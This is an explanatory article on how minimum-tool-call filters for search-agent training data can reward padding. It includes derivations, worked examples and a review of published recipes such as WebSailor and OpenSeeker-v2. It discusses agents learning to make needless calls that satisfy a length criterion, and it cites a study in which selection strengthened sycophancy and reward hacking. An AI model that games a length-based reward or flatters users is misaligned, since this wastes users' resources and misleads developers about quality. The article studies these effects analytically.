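# Filtering agent training trajectories by length and tool-call count: effects on long-horizon search and the risk of rewarding padding

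## Search agents, their trajectories and the filters applied to them

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by looking things up. It writes a query, reads the results, opens a page or two, and repeats this until it can answer. Developers often train such agents by recording a stronger model as it works on a set of questions, then training a smaller model to imitate the records. The smaller model also learns from these records when to stop. If nearly all the recorded questions took two searches, it learns to answer after two, and it will answer far too early on a question that takes thirty.

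A training record with two searches, in which the evidence was sufficient after the second, fits both the rule "stop when the evidence suffices" and the rule "stop after two searches". Adding more such records does not help distinguish the two rules. Only longer searches do, and the older question sets contain few of them. *OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) observes that two to five retrieval steps are enough for most questions in standard sets such as NQ and 2WikiMultiHopQA. One simple remedy is to train only on records with at least a set number of tool calls, which are requests to a search engine or some other outside tool. However, a record can be long because the question was hard or because the model made unnecessary calls, and the number of calls may be the same in both cases.

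### The agent loop

Most search agents follow a pattern that researchers call ReAct, in which the model alternates reasoning with action. At step t the model writes a piece of reasoning r_t and a tool call a_t. The tool runs and returns an observation o_t, for instance a list of results or the text of a page. All three go onto the end of the running history H, which starts with the question, the instructions and a description of the tools, and the model conditions on the whole of that history when it writes the next step:

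(r_t, a_t) ~ π(· | H_(t−1))

Here π is the model's probability distribution over what to write next. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools and gives an answer.

The full record of one run is its trajectory. Du, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSeeker-v2*, write a trajectory τ with T tool calls as

τ = (r_1, a_1, o_1, r_2, a_2, o_2, …, r_T, a_T, o_T, r_(T+1), y)

where y is the answer and r_(T+1) is the reasoning just before it. In this notation T counts tool calls and nothing else. Other papers count differently. Li and colleagues treat the answer itself as the last action, so a run of T steps in their notation has T − 1 tool calls. Some papers count turns, meaning messages by the model, and a turn may hold no tool call, one or several. A minimum of ten turns and a minimum of ten calls can therefore let through different runs.

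Li and colleagues' agent has three fairly typical tools. *Search* returns a list of titles, addresses and short excerpts, *open* fetches the full text of a page, and *find* locates an exact string on the open page. Suppose an agent with these tools is asked which play a world chess champion with a doctorate in mathematics helped to write. A run might go like this.

| Call | Request | What comes back | Contribution |
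|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for world chess champions with a doctorate in mathematics | Excerpts naming Max Euwe and Emanuel Lasker | Necessary: supplies the candidates |
| 2 | Open a biography of Euwe | Chess books and a teaching career, no play | Useful dead end: rules Euwe out |
| 3 | Open a biography of Lasker | A play written with his brother, *Vom Menschen die Geschichte* | Necessary: supplies the answer |
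| 4 | Search for Lasker's play with his brother | The same biography | Padding: adds nothing |

The agent then answers, so T = 4. Calls 1 and 3 are necessary because the evidence the agent gathered would not support the answer if either were removed. Call 2 found no play, but it ruled out one of two candidates that the agent could not yet choose between. Failed exploration of this kind is not padding, although someone who already knew the answer might remove the call. Call 4 is padding because it returned a page the agent had already read. If the same request had returned a library's catalogue entry for the play, it would have provided a second source and could fairly be counted as a check. A call's label therefore depends partly on what the call returned, which the agent could not fully know in advance.

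A luckier agent would have opened Lasker's biography first and finished in two calls. So the question has correct runs with T = 2, T = 3 and T = 4, which differ because of luck and one wasted search.

### How developers make the training data

The model that produces the recorded runs is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. *OpenResearcher* is a convenient example because Li and colleagues released the whole pipeline. They drew about 6,000 questions with known answers from MiroVerse, a collection whose questions often take even a strong teacher dozens of tool calls. A failed run is hard to interpret if the evidence was missing, so they first searched the web using each question and its answer, saved about 10,000 supporting documents, and mixed these into 15 million ordinary web documents. The teacher, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, then searched this fixed collection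 without access to the answers. Li and colleagues removed runs that exceeded the model's context (the amount of text it can take in at once), contained malformed tool calls or reached no conclusion within the budget. More than 97,000 trajectories remained, or about sixteen per question.

The next step was rejection sampling, which means drawing several trajectories per question and keeping those that pass a test, usually a correct final answer. About 55,000 of the trajectories passed, a little under three in five. Because the test checks only the final answer y, it keeps a run that guessed correctly and rejects a careful run that stopped one step before the right answer. It also does nothing about padding. On the chess question, the run with four calls and the run with two both pass.

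Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the student to reproduce what the teacher wrote. For one trajectory, the student's training maximises

Σ log π(r_t, a_t | H_(t−1)) + log π(r_(T+1), y | H_T)

with the sum running over t = 1 to T. Developers usually leave the observations out of this objective, since the tools produce them and the student never has to. The first part consists of T decisions to make another call, and the second part is the single decision to stop and answer. Nothing in the formula registers whether a call was worth making, so the student gets the same push towards call 4 in the chess example as towards call 3. Long trajectories also contribute more terms. Unless the developer rescales the loss, one run of sixty calls weighs about as much as thirty runs of two, if their steps are of similar length.

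In reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own attempts instead of the teacher's records. A verifier scores each attempt, often only on whether the answer is correct, and the update makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. As Chen, Faria and colleagues explain in *DR Tulu 2*, this therefore requires questions, verifiers to score the answers and a search environment for the student to practise in, where a single attempt often takes hundreds of searches.

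### Rules about length

Filtering for correctness leaves a large pool of trajectories, which developers can easily thin with rules about length. A minimum-call filter discards every trajectory with fewer than a set number of tool calls or turns. A maximum is often imposed as a budget during the run rather than as a filter afterward; Du and colleagues, for example, allow their agent 200 tool calls per trajectory. A token limit instead caps the amount of text, so ten calls that open long pages can reach it when fifty brief searches would not. Li and colleagues set a limit of 256,000 tokens and trained on whole trajectories. Truncating them would have removed the part that shows when to stop.

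Upper limits remove degenerate trajectories, in which the agent gets stuck in a loop or repeats one call until the budget runs out. They also remove some legitimate searches that needed to run longer. Every filtered set has some upper limit, even where the developer describes only a lower one.

In contrast to the minimum, another rule favors short trajectories by keeping only the shortest correct one for each question. On the chess question, it would keep the run with two calls. This removes much of the padding, but the shortest correct run may be one in which the teacher remembered or guessed the answer without looking anything up.

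The shortest-run rule makes a selection within a question, because it compares trajectories that answer the same thing. A developer can also use length for selection across questions, for instance by dropping every question that the teacher tends to finish quickly. The minimum-call filter mixes the two. In the form that Du and colleagues give it, the filter takes a raw set of questions q paired with trajectories τ and returns

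D = {(q, τ) ∈ D_raw : T(τ) ≥ T_min}

where T_min is the threshold. The rule compares each trajectory with one fixed number, whatever the question. If all the runs for a question fall below T_min, the question disappears from the training set. If the runs fall on both sides, the question stays and the filter keeps only its longer runs. With T_min = 4, the only chess run to survive is the one that contains the pointless search.

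Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what T(τ) measures, and there are three candidates. One is the difficulty of the question. A question that chains together six obscure facts will take several lookups whoever attempts it. Du and colleagues, who apply a strict filter of this kind, defend it on roughly this ground, arguing that short trajectories often come from questions that can be answered by direct lookup or shallow keyword matching. If T(τ) mostly reflects difficulty, the filter selects harder questions with little computation, and the runs it keeps are longer because their questions required more work.

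The number of calls can also reflect how thoroughly the agent searched. On the same question, an agent may accept the first plausible name in one run, but in another rule out the rivals and confirm the answer in a second source. In that case, the filter would select for good habits and be useful even on questions of moderate difficulty.

A trajectory's length also depends on how wasteful the agent is. Two runs can gather identical evidence and differ only in how often they repeat a query or reopen a page. A filter that favours the longer run gives the student model examples of wasted calls in trajectories that end with a correct answer.

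A single trajectory's T is the sum of necessary calls, exploration, checks and padding, and the threshold applies to that total. Comparing several trajectories for the same question can partly separate these components. If all sixteen runs on a question are long, the question is probably hard. If they range from five calls to sixty, most of the spread must come from the agent or from chance. This comparison can still mislead, because a teacher that pads everything will make every question look hard.

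### The benchmarks and the current frontier

Four benchmarks recur in research on search agents. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the open web but short and easy to check, according to LLM Reference's *BrowseComp* page. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026) adapts BrowseComp by replacing the live web with a fixed, human-verified collection of documents, so that every agent searches the same material. GAIA, from 2023, tests general-purpose assistants on questions that require some mix of browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. xbench-DeepSearch, from 2025, is a smaller set of hard search questions, originally in Chinese.

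The fixed collection in *BrowseComp-Plus* lets researchers change the search engine and hold everything else constant. With BM25, a retriever that matches keywords, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 55.9 percent of the questions. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches by meaning, it answered 70.1 percent and made fewer search calls. So T depends on the tools as well as on the question and the agent, and a threshold of twenty calls is stricter with a good search engine than with a poor one. T also depends on how the work is divided among the tools, since an agent with separate *open* and *find* tools may need two calls to reach a passage that another agent reaches in one.

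The 30-billion-parameter student that Li and colleagues trained scored 54.8 percent on *BrowseComp-Plus*, compared with 20.8 percent for its base model. On the live web, it scored 26.3 percent on BrowseComp (up from 10.6 for the base model), 64.1 percent on GAIA (up from 50.5) and 65.0 percent on xbench-DeepSearch (up from 55.0). Differences like these are evidence about training data but don't show what the best search agents can do.

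The best systems score above 90 percent on BrowseComp. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 has the highest score on public lists, 93.3 percent in June 2026 with several agents working together; R&D World (2026) gives 88.0 percent for the same model as a single agent. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads LLM Reference's list with 92.1 percent in October 2026 and a limit of 500 steps. Small models can also score far above the twenties. Steel.dev lists AREX-2, an open model of 27 billion parameters from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, at 84.0 percent in September 2026, with up to 1,500 turns allowed.

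## What a minimum-call filter selects for, in theory

Supervised fine-tuning has no explicit reward, but the developer scores the trajectories by choosing which to keep. A short derivation shows that imitating the kept trajectories raises the student's expected score under the filtering rule. Fine-tuning on trajectories filtered by length is therefore a mild form of reinforcement learning with length in the reward.

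In *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (2020), Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta described reinforcement learning as supervised learning on "good data" and cited versions of this view going back to 1997. One simple method they mention is to collect a model's attempts, keep the 10% with the highest reward and train the model to imitate them. The appendix of *DeepSeekMath* (2024) applies the same view to language models and treats the correctness check as the reward function in rejection sampling.

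### From a filter to a reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the case that matters here, in which every trajectory scores either 0 or 1. Take a single question. Let μ(τ) be the probability that the teacher produces trajectory τ, and π(τ) the probability that the student does. Let F(τ) be 1 if the filter keeps τ and 0 if it discards it. If F were a reward, the student's expected reward would be

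J(π) = Σ π(τ) F(τ)

with the sum running over all trajectories. Reinforcement learning would estimate this from the student's own runs, but the developer has only the teacher's. Importance sampling gets around the problem by rewriting an average over one distribution as a weighted average over another. Multiplying and dividing by μ(τ) gives

J(π) = Σ μ(τ) u(τ) F(τ), where u(τ) = π(τ) / μ(τ)

The weight u is above 1 for a run that the student is more likely than the teacher to produce. The probabilities of the tool results cancel out of u because both models use the same search engine.

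The next step uses the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, which holds for every positive u. The two sides are equal at u = 1, and the left side is larger everywhere else. Substituting it gives

J(π) ≥ Σ μ(τ) F(τ) [1 + log π(τ) − log μ(τ)]

Only the term with log π(τ) depends on the student. If c is the share of the teacher's runs that the filter keeps, and D is the set of kept runs, that term equals c times the average of log π(τ) over D. So

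J(π) ≥ c · E_D[log π(τ)] + constant

Apart from the tool results, log π(τ) is the sum of log-probabilities that SFT maximises, so SFT on the kept runs raises a lower bound on the expected reward. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) prove the same result line by line in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*.

The derivation assumes that the teacher could have produced any run that the student can produce. Otherwise μ(τ) would be zero for some runs and the division would fail. Since F is never negative, leaving those runs out can only lower the right-hand side, so the bound still holds but is looser. The derivation also assumes that the teacher stays fixed while the student trains, since otherwise the terms in μ would not be constant. Trajectories recorded from a separate model meet this second assumption.

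The bound is exact only where u = 1, and Qin and Springenberg point out that it loosens as the student moves away from the model that produced the data. Raising a loose lower bound does not guarantee that J rises at every step. However, a student that perfectly fits the objective reproduces the distribution of kept runs, all of which score 1. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes SFT as moving the student towards the teacher's distribution reweighted by reward.

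*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar reward from the gradient. It shows that the SFT update equals a reinforcement learning update with a reward of 1 for an exact match with the demonstration and an extra weight of 1/π(τ). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a student learns only from behaviour it produces. The extra weight removes that limit, so a long run that the student would almost never produce can still affect it strongly, and a student that doesn't pad can learn to.

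### What the threshold rewards

When a developer applies a minimum-call filter after a correctness check, the implied reward is

F(τ) = 1 if the answer is correct and T(τ) ≥ T_min, and 0 otherwise

The rule doesn't measure what the calls achieved. On the chess question with T_min = 4, the run with the redundant fourth search scores 1 and every shorter run scores 0, so the whole reward depends on that search.

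Extra calls help a run pass this filter only if they bring it up to T_min, whereas some reinforcement learning rewards depend explicitly on the number of calls. The filter is therefore most likely to favour padding on questions that need slightly fewer than T_min calls, because one or two unnecessary searches are enough to reach the threshold and most teachers will sometimes make them.

A selection rule can also change behaviour outside its criteria. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested rejection sampling, with SFT on answers that a separately trained reward model had chosen from a model's candidates. Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) fell in only 10 percent of the training runs and usually grew in the rest. Reward hacking, in which a model games its score, fell in 13 of 20 runs, which could easily be chance. These experiments did not involve search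 or length, but they show that a filter meant to raise quality can strengthen an unwanted habit when that habit makes a candidate more likely to pass.

### A worked example

How much padding a filter adds depends on how often the teacher pads and how many questions fall below the threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 percent of questions need 3 calls and 30 percent need 12. The teacher adds 8 needless calls in 20 percent of its runs on each kind of question, and every run ends with a correct answer. The developer can keep either every run with at least 6 calls or every run on questions whose median run has at least 6 calls.

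| Kind of run | Calls | Runs per 100 | Kept by the 6-call minimum | Kept by the median rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, no padding | 3 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy question, padded | 11 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Hard question, no padding | 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Hard question, padded | 20 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | | 100 | 44 | 30 |
| Padded share | | 20% | 45% | 20% |

The 6-call minimum discards 56 runs, none of which contained a wasted call, and keeps all 20 padded runs. The padded share therefore rises from 20 of 100 runs to 20 of 44, or 45 percent. On the easy questions, every remaining run is padded, so a student that copied the set perfectly would never answer an easy question in three calls. A developer would not detect this change by checking the answers, because all 100 runs had correct answers before filtering.

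The example also shows how loose the bound can become. On an easy question the filter keeps one run in five, so the teacher's expected reward is 0.2. A student that copies the kept runs perfectly has an expected reward of 1, but the lower bound on that reward, with the constant included, is only 0.52.

### Selection across questions and within a question

The derivation covered a single question. Over a whole training set, the share of kept runs that belong to question q is

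p(q | D) = p(q) · c_q / c

where p(q) is the question's share before filtering, c_q is the fraction of its runs that the filter keeps, and c is the fraction kept overall. This is the selection across questions. In the example, c_q is 0.2 for easy questions and 1 for hard ones, so easy questions fall from 70 percent of the set to 32 percent, while hard ones rise from 30 percent to 68.

Filtering the runs within a question changes which ones represent it. On an easy question where 80 percent of the runs have no padding, the filter leaves only padded runs. On a hard question it changes nothing, because all the runs pass.

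A harder mix of questions gives the student more practice at long searches without rewarding it for lengthening any particular search, because the student does not choose its questions. Only selection within a question favors a longer run over a shorter one that reached the same answer. Developers who want harder questions can avoid favoring longer runs by discarding questions instead of runs, as the median rule does. It drops the easy questions, whose median is 3 calls, and keeps every run on the hard ones, so the share of padded runs stays at 20 percent.

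The median rule has drawbacks. It needs several runs per question, which a developer may not have, although Li and colleagues collected about sixteen for *OpenResearcher*. It also fails if the teacher pads more than half its runs on a question, because the median is then padded too. In this example, it keeps only 30 runs, none of them on easy questions, while the 6-call minimum keeps 44.

Selecting the longest runs within each question favors padding much more strongly than a fixed minimum does. Suppose a teacher pads one run in five, and the developer draws sixteen runs per question and keeps only the longest. At least one of the sixteen will be padded 97 percent of the time, so the training set will be almost entirely padded.

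### One round of imitation and many

With a fixed teacher, the student can only learn padding that the teacher already produced. The student's own trajectories never go through the filter, so training can't reinforce any easier way it might find to reach the threshold, such as repeating one query five times. A single round of imitation therefore leads to less exploitation of the reward than repeated self-training would.

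Qin and Springenberg illustrate the limit of one round of filtering with a choice between two levers. The left lever pays out half the time and the right one always does. The data come from a model that picks at random, and the filter keeps only the pulls that paid out, which leaves twice as many right pulls as left. A student trained on the filtered data chooses the right lever two-thirds of the time and succeeds in 5 of 6 attempts, which is better than the random model's 3 in 4 but short of the optimum. Further training on the same data does not help. If the student generated the next data set, the same filter would raise its share of right pulls to 4/5, and another round would raise it to 8/9.

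Padding follows the same arithmetic if the student learns one general habit of padding instead of separate habits for easy and hard questions. This can happen without any model intending to game the filter. In the worked example, a padded run always passes, while a run without padding passes only if the question is hard, as 30 percent are. One round raises the padding rate from 20 to 45 percent, and with a fixed teacher it stays there. If each student became the next round's teacher, the rate would reach 74, 90 and 97 percent after the second, third and fourth rounds.

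*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeatedly retraining a generative model on samples curated according to a reward model maximises the expected reward. Its motivating case is image generators that retrain on pictures their users picked. Le Roux and colleagues explain why training on a single batch doesn't reach that maximum. Training without negative examples pushes the student to stay close to the model that produced the data, which limits its progress until someone draws new samples. They treat this as a drawback, but it also offers protection if the reward is flawed.

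*EvolveSearch* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explicitly favored long runs over repeated rounds of training, alternating reinforcement learning with SFT on a 7-billion-parameter model. In each round, the model attempted 8,000 new questions sixteen times each, with at most ten searches per attempt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the correct, well-formatted attempts, then the one with the most tool calls for each question, and finally the 2,000 with the most calls from the current and earlier rounds. They trained the original base model on this set and used the resulting model to start the next round of reinforcement learning. Because each round's attempts came from a model trained on the previous selection, a habit could carry over through the data even though SFT always restarted from the same base.

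The average number of searches on test questions rose over the rounds, although about three were enough for most questions. Over three rounds, accuracy also rose from 74.2 to 76.2 percent on the question sets used in training and from 51.5 to 53.7 percent on others. A version trained only by reinforcement learning ended at 73.8 and 53.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues interpret the extra searches as the model gathering more information, and the higher accuracy partly supports that. However, they did not count how many of the added searches were necessary, so a mixture of useful searching and padding could produce the same figures. The limit of ten searches also left little room for the number to keep growing, and the reinforcement learning between rounds rewarded only format and correctness.

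### Learning when to stop

An agent's decision to stop depends on the whole history, but the number of calls so far is part of that history and the student can learn to use it. A simple measure is the share of runs that stop after t calls, out of all those that got that far:

s_t = (runs with T = t) / (runs with T ≥ t)

A minimum-call filter sets s_t to zero for every t below T_min, regardless of what the agent had found by then. In the worked example, s_3 falls from 56 percent to zero.

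The missing examples matter because they include most of the cases in which the teacher stopped as soon as it had enough evidence. It did so in 80 of 100 runs before filtering, but in only 24 of the 44 kept runs (55 percent), all on hard questions. A student might still learn from those 24 to stop when the evidence suffices, and so stop after three calls on an easy question. But it might instead learn never to stop before the sixth call, since every kept run is consistent with that rule. The theory does not determine which a given student will learn. The median rule leaves the same gap, though it excludes the 14 runs that kept searching after an easy question was settled.

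Each trajectory stops only once, so longer trajectories also make stops a smaller share of the training data. The unfiltered set in the example has one stop for every 7.3 calls, and the filtered set has one for every 12.8. For the same amount of training text, a student with limited data and capacity therefore gets less practice at deciding when to stop. The smaller share would not bias a student that had learned perfectly what to do in every situation.

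### How the loss weights long runs

The loss function determines how much each run that passes the filter counts in training. Suppose 10 percent of these runs have 60 turns, 90 percent have 6, and the turns are of similar length. In every hundred runs, the ten long ones contain 600 turns and the ninety short ones contain 540. If the loss is a sum over turns, the long runs make up 53 percent of it. If those runs are long because the teacher model searched aimlessly, much of the training teaches the student model to do the same.

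The derivation above uses a sum because the log-probability of a trajectory is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts. Many descriptions of SFT use an average instead. *DeepSeekMath* divides each output's loss by its length in tokens, and Zhang and colleagues divide by the number of tokens the agent wrote, excluding tool results. With an average, the 60-turn runs count for 10 percent of the loss, the same as their share of the trajectories.

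Averaging also changes the implied reward. Qin and Springenberg show that the bound extends to graded rewards, and dividing a kept run's loss by its length L is equivalent to giving it a reward of 1/L instead of 1. Among the runs that pass the filter, shorter ones then get a higher reward, and a run that only just reaches the threshold gets the highest. The threshold still excludes shorter runs, so averaging reduces the bias toward very long runs but doesn't restore any examples of early stopping. It also gives less weight to the stopping decision in long runs, since the final turn of a 60-turn run gets a tenth of the weight that the final turn of a 6-turn run gets.

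### When the filter works as intended

The case for the filter is strong if the teacher rarely pads. Suppose the padding rate in the worked example is 2 percent instead of 20. The 6-call minimum then keeps 31.4 of every hundred runs, and 30 of those are on hard questions. The few easy runs that survive are still all padded, and the padded share of the kept set is 6.4 percent, about three times the original rate. But the developer gets nearly the same set as under the median rule, and needs only one run per question and no judgment of difficulty.

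The argument also depends heavily on the example's assumption that the 8 extra calls are needless. If they were useful checks, the filter would raise the share of careful runs from 20 to 45 percent by the same calculation, and preferring the longer run for a question would be an advantage.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) gives a more general condition for when selecting on an imperfect score helps. It considers models that retrain on data selected using one reward while their users care about another. If the two rewards are positively correlated across the current model's outputs, in the sense the proof specifies, the users' reward rises in the next round. Otherwise it may oscillate or move away from its maximum. For a search agent, call count would be part of the selection reward, and search quality would be the users' reward. Because the correlation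 has to hold for the current model's outputs, a threshold that works on a careful teacher's runs could stop working after a few rounds of self-training, once most of the variation in length comes from padding.

The two possible errors also differ in severity. An unnecessary search uses some time, money and context, whereas an agent that stops too early on a hard question usually gets it wrong. A developer whose users ask mostly hard questions may reasonably accept some padding to get a more persistent agent. In the unfiltered example set, 56 percent of runs end after three calls, which makes them poor examples for questions that need twelve. The filter is less suitable for an agent that mostly handles simple questions, because it has removed every example of a short search on such questions.

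## Minimum-call filters in published training recipes

Several teams that train search agents report requiring a minimum number of tool calls per trajectory, though some don't publish the number. Most describe the rule in a sentence or two within a longer list of filters. They treat the number of calls mainly as a measure of difficulty, and few discuss whether it could also measure waste.

### Thresholds and stated reasons

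The lowest published minimum is three tool calls. *WebWatcher* (Geng, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which trains an agent to work with images and text, discards trajectories with fewer calls to encourage multi-step reasoning over shortcuts. Before this filter, each trajectory's final answer is checked against the reference, and GPT-4o reads each step and rejects runs with contradictions, invented content or unjustified tool calls. This review could catch runs that reach three calls through a pointless search. However, GPT-4o also produced the trajectories, so it may accept flaws that are typical of its own output.

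*SearchArt* (Mei, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a recipe from Huawei Cloud, keeps runs of 3 to 100 turns. A minimum of three has much less effect here, because the trajectories for the main set of search questions have between 20 and 149 turns, so it removes none of them. It could only affect the other material, such as questions modelled on everyday user requests. The upper limit matters more, since 21 percent of the search trajectories have at least 80 turns and the longest have more than 100. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the runs it removed, which these recipes generally don't report.

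*Iris* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires at least K turns with a tool call, to discard shallow cases that a direct lookup could resolve. It does not give the value of K. It combines the minimum with checks for degenerate trajectories, because a run stuck in a loop can pass any minimum. One check compresses successive stretches of the text with zlib, a standard compression library. Repetitive text shrinks far more than ordinary prose, so an unusually high compression ratio indicates a loop. Other checks detect repeated lines and consecutive calls with identical arguments. Neither the minimum nor these checks would catch a reworded search for something the agent already knew, so *Iris* uses a separate judge of single turns for that.

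Iris also alternates SFT with reinforcement learning, and these later rounds use a different filter. Liu and colleagues take questions that the current model answers correctly in some of its attempts but no more than half, and keep the shortest correct run for each that still meets a minimum number of tool-call turns. They intend the minimum to exclude lucky guesses and the preference for short runs to discourage unnecessary search. This avoids much of the problem in the earlier worked example, where padding entered the training set through easy questions. The success-rate limit removes most easy questions, and the rule then selects the least padded run that meets the minimum. That run could still be padded if every efficient one fell below the minimum.

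*OffSeeker* (2026) sets its minimum in tokens rather than tool calls, and drops runs shorter than 8,000 tokens or longer than 128,000. It excludes short runs because they usually come from overly simple tasks. But a run can reach 8,000 tokens by opening one long page, so the minimum does not guarantee repeated searching.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *WebDancer* that they "filter out trajectories with more than two actions", which leaves the threshold unclear. Taken literally, the rule removes every run with more than two actions, but their two training sets average 4.56 and 2.31. If they meant that they kept only those runs, every run would have at least three actions, so an average of 2.31 would still be impossible. The numbers would fit if the rule counted the final answer as an action and the averages did not, which would make the minimum two tool calls.

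The table compares the recipes that state a minimum with *OpenResearcher*, which has none. It also includes *WebSailor*, by Li, Zhang and Yin (2025), and *OpenSeeker-v2*, by Du and colleagues, both of which rely more heavily on the filter.

| Recipe | Shortest run kept | Upper limit | Reason for the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WebSailor* | 6 calls | 32,000 tokens | Complex reasoning and planning usually take more steps |
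| *WebWatcher* | 3 calls | None listed | Discourages shortcuts and one-step answers |
| *SearchArt* | 3 turns | 100 turns | None given |
| *Iris* | K tool-call turns, value not given | 262,144 tokens | Removes cases that a direct lookup could resolve |
| *OpenSeeker-v2* | T_min calls, value not given | 200 calls | Removes simple questions |
| *OffSeeker* | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Short runs usually come from overly simple tasks |
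| *OpenResearcher* | No minimum | 256,000 tokens | |

### WebSailor

Li, Zhang and Yin, at Alibaba, observed that open search agents scored close to zero on BrowseComp and blamed the training questions, which mostly needed one search or a fixed series of lookups. To make harder questions, they started from obscure entities in the database Wikidata, gathered related facts from the web, and built a graph by moving at random from one entity to another. They based each question on part of a graph and deliberately made its details vague. An exact date might become "in the early 2010s", and a name might be reduced to an initial.

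Open reasoning models such as QwQ-32B then attempted the questions. Li, Zhang and Yin kept the models' tool calls and results but discarded their reasoning, which was long enough to fill the student's context. Another model wrote a short justification for each call instead. This makes the trajectories compact but may disguise padding. The second model had to justify every call, so even a redundant search would get a plausible reason.

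Trajectories were then kept only if the answer was correct, the length did not exceed 32,000 tokens, and there were more than five tool calls. The last rule excludes runs with few calls, while the token limit restricts how long each call can be as calls are added. A run of six calls can use about 5,300 tokens per call, but a run of thirty, the agent's maximum, has to average under 1,100. The filters therefore favour runs with many brief steps. Only a little over 2,000 examples were used for SFT, which prepared the model for reinforcement learning.

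Li, Zhang and Yin explicitly use the number of tool calls as a proxy for difficulty. To show that their questions were hard, they compared the number of calls in correct runs on their own questions, on WebDancer's training set and on BrowseComp. More than half of the WebDancer runs used just two calls, and almost none used more than ten. Many of the runs on their own questions used more than five calls and some more than twenty, which was close to the pattern on BrowseComp.

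They also measured difficulty more directly, by giving two models browsing tools and recording how often each one answered correctly.

| Model | WebDancer's questions | WebSailor's questions | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90.2% | 47.3% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.4% | 38.9% | 9.5% |

The questions with longer runs were harder, although Li, Zhang and Yin found that some of the errors came from questions with more than one defensible answer. This is reasonable evidence that call counts track difficulty across whole question sets. But the filter acts on individual runs, whose lengths also depend on luck and padding. The comparison with BrowseComp used the data from before the minimum-call filter, so the resemblance came from the questions, and removing the short runs afterwards would have made the two distributions less alike.

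The 32-billion-parameter WebSailor scored 10.5 percent on BrowseComp, compared with 2.5 percent for a WebDancer agent built on a model of the same family and size. On GAIA the scores were 53.2 and 40.7 percent. The two recipes differ in their questions, reasoning text and reinforcement learning, so the gap can't be credited to the filter.

Another experiment shows that tool-use behaviour learned in SFT can persist through reinforcement learning. Li, Zhang and Yin ran reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter model with and without prior SFT. With SFT, the number of tool calls started high and stayed there. Without it, the number rose steadily but remained much lower, and final accuracy was worse, especially on BrowseComp. The reward depended only on format and correctness, so it did not directly favour or penalise long runs. This suggests that a filter applied before SFT could still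 influence behaviour after reinforcement learning, at least over the 50 steps they ran. However, they did not train a version on the unfiltered trajectories, so the experiment shows the value of SFT but not of the minimum.

A student trained only on runs of six or more calls might get easy questions wrong or search far more than it needs to. WebSailor's developers tested it on 200 random questions from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and it was more accurate than every other method they tried. But they discuss only accuracy and give no call counts, so the test doesn't show whether WebSailor searched more than it needed to.

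WebSailor acknowledges as a limitation that its agent sometimes makes several calls on questions that look simple, which the paper calls "over-thinking". When the researchers read such runs, they found that the agent was often checking its first finding against another source instead of searching aimlessly. If so, many of the extra calls were checks and not padding. The researchers don't say how many runs they read or what share of the calls were useful, so this is a plausible impression more than a measurement.

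*WebSailor-V2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the successor to WebSailor, may have dropped the rule. It reports using rejection sampling to maintain the quality of its SFT trajectories but mentions no minimum number of calls, though the team may have used one without reporting it. After SFT alone, the new agent scored 24.4 percent on BrowseComp, about twice the 12.0 percent that the largest original WebSailor scored after its full training. The new agent also had a newer base model, a context four times as long as the original's training limit, denser question graphs and two more tools, any of which could have made up for the loss of a filter.

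### OpenSeeker-v2

Of these recipes, OpenSeeker-v2 gives the filter the most prominence, and Du and colleagues list it as one of three changes from their first version. The other two were enlarging the graphs of web sources behind each question, so that questions would require evidence from more places, and giving the agent more tools. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 10,600 trajectories, using only a single SFT run with no further tuning.

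The results were strong for such a simple method. The comparison below includes Tongyi DeepResearch, an Alibaba agent of similar size that also went through additional pre-training and reinforcement learning. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp.

| Agent | Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSeeker, version 1 | SFT | 29.5% | 48.4% | 74.0% |
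| OpenSeeker-v2 | SFT | 46.0% | 58.1% | 78.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Pre-training, SFT and reinforcement learning | 43.4% | 46.7% | 75.0% |

*OpenSeeker*, the first version, used SFT on 11,700 samples. The second version scored 16.5 points higher on BrowseComp with slightly fewer trajectories, but they were much longer, averaging 64.67 steps against 46.97. Multiplying average length by the number of trajectories gives about 25 percent more trajectory steps in total, so some of the gain could come from having more text to imitate, whatever its quality.

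Du and colleagues hypothesize that the long, difficult trajectories were crucial. They made all three changes together and did not train a version without the filter. They also do not report T_min or the share of trajectories the filter removed, so the rise in average length could have come from any of the changes.

Two invented cases show how much the filter's share of the increase could vary. Suppose the larger graphs and extra tools had already raised the average to 60 steps, and the filter then removed one run in ten, with those runs averaging 18 steps. The remaining runs would average 64.67 steps, and the filter would account for about a quarter of the increase. Now suppose the graphs and tools had no effect on length, and the filter removed four runs in ten, with those runs averaging 20.4 steps. The remaining runs would again average 64.67 steps, but the filter would account for the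 entire increase.

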